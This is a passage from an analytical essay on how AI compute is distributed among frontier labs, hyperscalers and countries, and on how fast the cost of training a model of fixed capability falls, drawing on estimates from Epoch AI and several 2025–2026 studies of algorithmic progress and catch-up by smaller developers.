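| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Unlike the other independent developers, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired) owned most of the chips it used.

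The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the first result.

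Anthropic's figure is less certain. It depends mostly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI may not have been impartial in describing a rival to its investors. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower number. But the bill could understate Anthropic's capacity, because much of that capacity may have arrived late in the year and the company uses many of Amazon's cheaper chips. The ranges for the labs inside Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how these companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else.

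The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all were running yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were working, and the share rises to about half. The second figure is probably too high, since a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips for the labs inside Google and Meta. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also from Epoch AI, concludes that the five probably had less than half of the total.

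Much of the rest is used for work that few people associate with powerful AI. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and videos to show people. Other chips run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or train systems for robotics, biology and image generation. Smaller language-model developers also use some of the rest. An inspector who visited only the five leading developers would therefore miss more than half of the world's AI compute, though much of that compute is used to choose videos.

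### Who decides what runs on a chip

A lab inside a large company has to compete for its owner's chips. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Those outside customers include Anthropic, which competes directly with Google DeepMind. Google's management could presumably move more chips to DeepMind once existing contracts allowed it, but Google would lose the cloud revenue from those chips.

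AI developers that rent hardware usually still decide how to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose how to divide their compute, though the machines belonged to others. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and he estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

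The exception is when a cloud company runs a developer's model as part of its own service, as Amazon and Microsoft do. The developer may earn money from those chips without being able to switch them to research. These arrangements accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Some of Anthropic's newer hardware has an even less obvious owner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces more than one gigawatt of TPUs to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists to buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed $34.5 billion in loans for the purchase. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses and may take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. Several other companies own the buildings and lease them to a firm called Fluidstack, and Google has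 guaranteed part of the rent.

The company that bought these chips trains no models. Anthropic decides how the chips are used for as long as it pays, and Broadcom has a claim on them if Anthropic doesn't pay. Google designed the chips, helps to secure the buildings that house them, and competes with Anthropic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists such ties among the features of the industry that may harm competition, citing companies that operate at several levels of the supply chain and hold stakes in one another.

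Rivals also rent hardware to each other directly. SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with enough revenue can evidently rent a competitor's hardware instead of building its own.

### Could two tenants end up with most of it?

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and did so again in 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates for a simple illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute, slightly more than they probably had at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year and the total triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

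share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles to 40 percent when (4/3)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. It doubles again, to 80 percent, after about 4.8 years. After about 5.6 years the formula gives more than 100 percent, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

The result is very sensitive to the rates. The world's compute recently grew 2.6 times in a year, and using that figure instead of three changes the result considerably.

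| Two labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 2.6× | 2.6× | Never | Never |

Recent spending doesn't show which row is most realistic. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But a dollar buys more computing power each year as chips improve, and less when rents rise, as they did in 2026.

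Chip production is one limit on how fast the two labs can grow. While they are small relative to the market, they can grow by taking over capacity that others would have used. Once they have most of that capacity, they can grow only as fast as factories produce new chips. In the original example, the world's compute would have to multiply about 200 times before the two labs reached 80 percent of it.

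Capital is the other limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that if the labs had used up the spare capacity, continuing to quadruple their computing power each year would require total spending to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of today's world output. This seems possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

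In the shorter term, the money appears to be available. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for the Anthropic projects described above, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

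Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 if the trend continues. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimates that the two companies will take about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and 40 to 50 percent in 2027. He expects this because they can outbid everyone else. Compute costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million in revenue from a megawatt.

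Patel's own figures allow a rough check of the forecast. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. The two labs would get about 9 gigawatts in 2026 and 22 or 23 in 2027. To have half of everything added over the three years, they would need about 62 percent of the 2028 additions. Newer chips do more work per watt, which helps the labs because their share is largest in the later years. If efficiency doubled annually, they would need about 54 percent. Counting older chips held by others would raise the requirement slightly. The forecast therefore depends on the labs' share of new compute rising again in 2028, to more than half.

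Patel himself doubts that the two labs can reach 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028, even though extrapolating their growth would put them there. They would have to take 70 to 80 percent of new compute and might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to rent out that much. He also thinks safety rules could slow the labs by keeping their best models off the market, since their older models earn less once competitors have caught up.

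The forecast is plausible but needs several things to go right for the same two companies at once. It is also about who uses the chips rather than who owns them. If Patel is correct, the hyperscalers and various finance companies could still own most of the chips in 2028, while two companies renting them decide how most are used. Whether that position could then sustain itself depends on more than hardware.

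### The suppliers behind the buyers

All of these companies depend on a supply chain that is narrower than the market for compute. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the others. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs other than Huawei's. It prints its most advanced circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it uses mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. A few companies make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors.

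A shortage at any of these levels limits everyone above it, however much money they have. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026) summarises Patel's view that chip manufacturing will replace electricity as the main constraint by 2027, because TSMC and the memory makers have no spare capacity and new factories take years to build. Consistent with this, memory rose from 52 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63 percent by 2026, according to Epoch AI.

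Patel thinks even such high prices will be slow to increase supply. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the host estimates that about $6 billion of investment in chip factories is enough to produce a gigawatt of AI hardware every year, and that each gigawatt can then bring in $100 billion a year in revenue. Patel agrees that the incentive is enormous but says suppliers further down the chain take a long time to learn of the demand. Earlier in 2026, Zeiss did not think it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 lithography machines a year by 2030. It now thinks it does, and Patel thinks even that is too few. He doubts that the AI labs will pay for the expansion themselves within the next few years, because they need the cash for data centres.

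When orders exceed production, a chipmaker has to choose which customers to serve first, which gives it some power to decide who the large buyers will be. It may also prefer to have many customers, since having only two giant buyers would weaken its bargaining position. Patel argues in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is financing smaller cloud companies to keep the market from depending on a few customers. On this account, Nvidia's self-interest works against concentration among its buyers while preserving its own position.

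Suppliers matter more in this industry than they would in a stable one because the stock of chips is so new. If the world's compute grows 2.6 times in a year, more than 60 percent of it at the end of that year is less than a year old. A developer whose deliveries stopped would keep its existing machines, but at that rate it would lose most of its share of the world's compute within two years.

### What governments can forbid

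Governments can also restrict deliveries of chips, and they can use the law to control chips that are already running. The United States has relied mainly on restricting deliveries, by limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any leading American hyperscaler, and that their share had fallen over time. Controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, led to a pause in its official exports to China. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there.

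Customs records suggest a somewhat higher share for China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them to estimate that 72 percent of the compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. These figures measure where chips are rather than who owns them, so they aren't directly comparable with ownership figures. By either measure, the gap between the two countries is very large. One of Huawei's major data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

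Export controls explain only part of the difference. American companies were also spending far more, and Chinese companies can rent compute abroad, which the ownership estimate leaves out. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. That is enough for a serious AI developer, but China would need millions of chips to come near the American total.

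Very few governments can block sales of AI chips or the machines used to make them. The American government can restrict Nvidia's sales and the Dutch government can restrict ASML's, but most countries have no chip designer or lithography company to regulate. They can control data centres on their own territory, but these often hold little compute, since 72 percent of the world's total is in the United States.

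### How accurate is "a few large buyers"?

Five AI developers each used more than half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Microsoft's and Amazon's internal labs may have done so too. A newcomer would need tens of billions of dollars, or a backer willing to guarantee that amount, to reach that scale.

The term "buyers" is misleading because the companies that own the most AI hardware are often not the leading AI developers. Only Google and Meta are among the top five in both groups. A law that applied to whoever bought the hardware would cover Oracle, which mainly rents it out, and could miss Anthropic. Any rule based on compute therefore has to specify whether it means control through owning the hardware or through using it.

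More organisations can also get enough hardware to train models below the very largest. Hyperscalers owned 71 percent of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, which left nearly 6 million with other owners. SpaceX and Chinese companies had perhaps 1.6 million of these. Epoch AI notes that a lab with 1 million could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One such run therefore needs some tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, which many companies and most wealthy governments could rent. Hardly anyone outside the leading labs could have trained a model of that size in 2023, but three years later the main obstacle for a well-funded organisation is probably a lack of expertise.

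## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

A training run as large as GPT-4's would produce a better model today because methods have improved. The reply's second premise is that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling as methods improve. Specialists' estimates of how quickly it falls differ so much that the "medium term" could last one year or five.

Training gets cheaper for two reasons. A dollar buys more computation each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same level of ability. The cost of a training run is the number of operations times the price of each, so the two improvements multiply. If a dollar buys h times as many operations each year, and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of a, then after t years

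cost = original cost ÷ (h × a)^t

and the cost takes ln k ÷ ln(h × a) years to fall by a factor of k.

### Cheaper computation

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 1.3 times a year, even though chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Part of the long-run gain came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers. These have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little more can be gained this way.

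Chip performance per dollar has risen faster lately, by 49 percent a year since 2023 (90 percent interval: 36 to 66 percent), according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the total that buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then grew at a rate of roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Data on the largest training runs fit a similar rate. Their compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and their cost by a factor of 3.5, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

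A company that designs its own chips can get more computing power per dollar than one that buys or rents them. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, and Google's at what Google pays to have them made. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. A small company that rents Nvidia chips also has to cover the cloud provider's profit. On price alone, it may be two years or more behind a company that designs its own.

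### A model that costs $100 million

Suppose the computation to train a model costs $100 million today, and somebody with $1 million wants to train an equally capable one. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. It drops to about $26 million after one year, $6.6 million after two and $1.7 million after three, and reaches $1 million after about 3.4 years. This time would be very different if algorithms improved at another rate.

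| Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined yearly fall in cost | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3-fold | 17.6 years |
| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 78-fold | 1.1 years |

Using the recent hardware rate of 1.49 instead of 1.3 cuts the time in the first row to 11.5 years, but in the third only to 3.1 years. Algorithmic progress therefore matters much more than hardware progress, and is much harder to measure.

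The example covers only computation. Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, and there is no reason to expect wages to fall at the same rate. If the original project also needed $10 million of staff and data that never got cheaper, nobody could repeat it for $1 million, however good the algorithms became.

### From 3 times a year to 60

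The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who looked only at pre-training. They estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the price of using models rather than training them. It estimates that the price of a fixed test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with algorithms accounting for about threefold.

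Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got much higher numbers for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a series of scores, he took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute by release date. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

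That average depends heavily on one score, for which the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3, the first model to reach this score, used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. The drop is too large to reflect a week of real progress. Leaving out this score lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

Scher replies that Grok 3 doesn't explain the result. When he excludes it and another model that critics thought wasteful, he still gets an average fall of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. His own best estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. One critic who called the method unreliable still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. The figure of 60 is therefore better read as a high estimate than as Scher's considered view.

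Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly somebody can repeat what another developer has already done, rather than how much further better algorithms would take the leaders with the same compute. Premise 2 is about catch-up, so Scher's measure is the relevant one here. But many of the later models in his data are reasoning systems, which use more compute to answer each question. For example, he compares two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performs better and took about a tenth of the compute to train, but it costs more to run because it writes much longer answers. Developers may also have trained later models with the tests in mind.

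Anson Ho reviewed the whole range of estimates, including his own earlier work, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess, counting post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because most developers don't disclose their training compute, and tests become too easy before anyone can use them to follow a long trend. His 2024 study also wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result greatly in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. As a check, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model's better test results imply a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

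### Better data and help from older models

Ho also doubts that algorithms, in the ordinary sense of the word, could have improved so quickly. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs aren't different enough to explain that.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the improvement comes from better training data. Early developers used fairly raw text from the web, while later ones filter it heavily and add text written by other models. Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience, but Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author have since tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a publicly known training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025,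 and trained small models on combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 data to the best data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while the best recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Together, the two improvements gave only about a 15-fold saving over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 million model would take six and a half years to fall to $1 million. But the training runs were very small, and the experiment left out post-training and text written by models. The researchers also suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because they have room to learn from nearly everything.

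Text written by other models matters particularly for premise 2, because it lets a follower benefit from what a leader has already paid for. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include only the small model's compute, although it couldn't exist without the large model. Scher sees no reason to exclude such models, since developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. He is right about the follower's costs, but leaders can refuse to help. He mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

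### Gains that grow with scale

If methods have become roughly 3 times more efficient every year, researchers should be able to identify the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component of a model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the method for adjusting the parameters and the way the model keeps track of word order.

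Most of these changes gave less than a twofold saving. Together, and including the change of basic design described below, they gave a 7.9-fold saving, although multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7-fold. The team then added published estimates for improvements it hadn't tested, such as better data and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a gap of roughly 290-fold.

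Gundlach's team thinks most of the gap comes from improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger. The main one is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which leading language models still use. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the LSTM's loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067, and the Transformer's to the power −0.093. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, so

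saving ∝ C ÷ C^0.72 = C^0.28

Each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the saving about 3.6 times larger.

The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and training text. The earlier balance was nearly right for small models but increasingly wasteful for larger ones.

The team extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the switch to Transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else about 2.6-fold, for a total of 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, together save about 1,300-fold. Because gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and ln 1,300 ÷ ln 3,360 is 0.88, so it attributes 88 percent of the gains to these two changes.

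Small builders gained far less on this account. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give over ten years. If the 20-fold reduction took a decade, it amounts to about 1.35-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates, from an earlier version of the team's figures, that progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP was about half as fast as at the growing scale that developers used.

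These results depend on tiny models. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion, and the final experiments ran for three days on eight old Nvidia chips. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure assumes that the curves keep their shape while compute grows by another factor of 100,000. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two large changes would still account for most of the total. The team ran no experiments on data or post-training, where much of the recent progress has taken place.

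The saving at 10¹⁶ FLOP is also probably a poor guide to what real small builders get. Training Chinchilla took about 60 million times as much compute. A university or start-up that trains a language model today uses an amount somewhere between these two, and presumably gets a saving somewhere between them too.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported unchanged from elsewhere made it 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas a further 3 times, and new inventions a further 1.6 times. Much of the early progress came from catching up with methods that frontier researchers already used. A small builder with outdated methods can therefore improve very fast, but only for a while.

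### What scale-dependence means for a copy

Someone with a small budget can still benefit from a scale-dependent invention if they want to match a large old model, because the saving depends on the level of performance they are trying to reach. If researchers found a successor to the Transformer that cut compute 100-fold at the level of today's frontier, a start-up that knew how to use it could match today's frontier models with a hundredth of the compute.

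But each invention can make a given model cheaper only once. Frontier models of 2026 already use Transformers, and their developers know about the Chinchilla correction, so neither will make these models cheaper to copy. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because they are twice as efficient at every size. A follower may therefore save less than the historical average suggests, because today's leaders already use some of the inventions behind that average.

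### How much is "secret sauce"?

Instead of training their own models, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models that developers had released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. Their regression was

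ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures improvements shared across the whole field. The developer term captures the "secret sauce", the data and methods that make one company consistently more efficient than others. The remainder captures what is specific to a single model. All else equal, ten times the compute would raise a score from 30 percent to about 49 percent.

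Compute explains 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models, but 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by the team's figures used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Those figures rely on an outside website's guesses about models whose developers disclose little, and a large error in the figure for GPT-4.5 would change the comparison. The team repeated the analysis without these guesses and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

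Among the larger developers, however, the compute needed for a fixed score of 15 percent fell 50-fold within about two years, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Based on the regression coefficients, shared progress accounts for a 7.5-fold reduction, which is all that a developer who knew only the shared methods would have achieved. Nvidia's greater efficiency compared with Google accounts for about another tenfold. The product of the two exceeds 50 mainly because Minitron also scored slightly higher.

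That is about 3.5-fold a year from the midpoint of the first period to the midpoint of the last, close to the 2024 estimate. But the data are probably too noisy to support a yearly rate. The period term was already just as large in the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and this would mean that shared progress stopped for the rest of the study.

Using Minitron as the end point also makes the fall in compute look larger than it was. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The team calculates compute from a model's own parameters and training text, which leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

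When the team included small developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. Adding more models makes it more likely that the lowest compute estimate is badly wrong, or that the developer of that model trained it for the test. A score of 15 percent is also low, so models that reach it with little compute are weak evidence of how quickly somebody could copy a model with dangerous or commercially valuable abilities.

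### Why the two studies are compatible

Gundlach's team found small gains at small scale, while Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency mattered most below the frontier. But the two teams mean very different things by "small". Minitron used more than 2,000 times as much compute as the largest run in Gundlach's experiments. Gundlach's team also measured how much particular inventions lowered pre-training loss, whereas Mertens' team counted anything that raised a test score, including better data, fine-tuning and help from a larger model. These can help a developer enormously even if the basic design of the network hasn't changed.

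The studies' findings about the frontier are also consistent. Mertens' regression assumes that a given improvement in methods is equivalent to multiplying everyone's compute by the same factor. If some methods work better at larger scale, at least part of the extra benefit will appear in the regression as an effect of compute. So if Gundlach's team is right, we would expect Mertens to find that compute dominates at the frontier.

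Both studies are consistent with Premise 2, but costs don't fall automatically. A follower who can't learn Nvidia's methods misses a large part of the saving Mertens' team measured. If the best new methods look unimpressive in small experiments, as Gundlach's team suggests, somebody has to pay for large experiments to find them. The few large buyers may therefore be paying for much of the research that later makes AI cheaper for everyone else. AI systems that do research could speed this up, though Ho expects a shortage of compute to limit the effect.

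For a competent developer outside the leading companies, a gain from algorithms of 2- to 10-fold a year seems the most defensible range. The computation for a model that costs $100 million at the end of 2026 would then cost $1 million sometime between late 2028 and late 2031.

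## Whether small builders catch up with the largest

A model that costs $100 million to train at the end of 2026 may cost $1 million to train by 2031, but the companies that can afford the original will have the same cheaper chips and better methods, and probably more money to spend on them. The reply's third premise, that many actors will be able to build what only a few can build now, could therefore come true while small builders remain as far behind the frontier as they are today. Whether they remain that far behind depends heavily on how one measures the distance.

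### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance. Tucker and colleagues had earlier described the same two effects for data. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect moves the curve left and the performance effect moves it up. Both describe the same shift,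 so the improvements that let newcomers in also help the largest investors.

Suppose three actors spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on each training run, and hardware and algorithms together become 3.9 times more efficient every year. The richest actor reaches some new capability today, the second reaches it in 3.4 years and the third in 6.8. By then all three have the capability, but the richest actor's $100 million buys what would cost $1 trillion today. The three remain in the same order, with the same delays between them.

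The largest investors, however, have increased their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, a rise of about 2.8-fold a year. When the leaders' budgets grow faster than everyone else's, smaller builders take longer to catch up. Compute has also come to matter more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the share of frontier performance explained by scale rose from 77 to 88 percent over the period they studied.

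The other is that performance can have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain there. A ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled appliance accepts only twenty commands, its owner gains nothing when the software learns to recognise rarer words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect does little for the leaders while the access effect continues for everyone else, so the gap closes. Whether small builders catch up therefore depends heavily on how common such ceilings are.

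### Why diminishing returns might favour small budgets

Gundlach and colleagues give the most optimistic answer for small builders. They argue that the scaling law for loss limits how much a model can improve. They call a model "meek" if its developer has a small, fixed budget, and compare it with one whose developer increases spending 3.57-fold a year. In their comparison, both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP, and benefit equally as hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

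The small builder's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year. The leader's grows by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14 times. By the loss formula introduced at the start, which has a floor of 1.7, the gap between them after t years is

gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

| Years | Leader's budget as a multiple of the small builder's | Small builder's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
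|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 113 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap first widens, because the leader moves down the curve faster. Then the leader gets close to the floor of 1.7, where even enormous spending buys very little, and the small builder keeps coming. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

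t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The result of this formula depends heavily on the exponent but not on the starting budget. With Kaplan's older exponent for model training, 0.057, the peak comes after about nine years.

The time until the leaders' advantage peaks is counted from when the small budget was itself enough for a frontier model. For $1,000, that was 2017. GPT-2 cost between $25,000 and $50,000 in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over a budget of that size should have peaked in the early to middle 2020s. Jayson Lynch, one of the three researchers, told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

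The same numbers are less encouraging for anyone who cares about when a capability becomes available, because the small builder falls further behind in time. Because 14 is roughly 3.92 raised to the power 1.93, the small builder needs 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach any given loss. It reaches the leader's five-year level after almost ten years, and the leader's ten-year level after more than nineteen. The delay therefore grows from under five years to more than nine, while the gap in loss shrinks by half.

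It is also hard to say how small a gap of 0.01 is. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts the text better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and roughly 220, less than a page, after twenty. Real readers are much worse at this than an ideal observer, but two models are not yet interchangeable if an ideal observer can tell them apart within a page.

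### Mixed evidence from test scores

Loss is only a proxy for capability, so Gundlach and colleagues also translated it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores rise along an S-shaped curve as loss falls, and the gap again opens and then closes. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row, and useful work usually has many steps.

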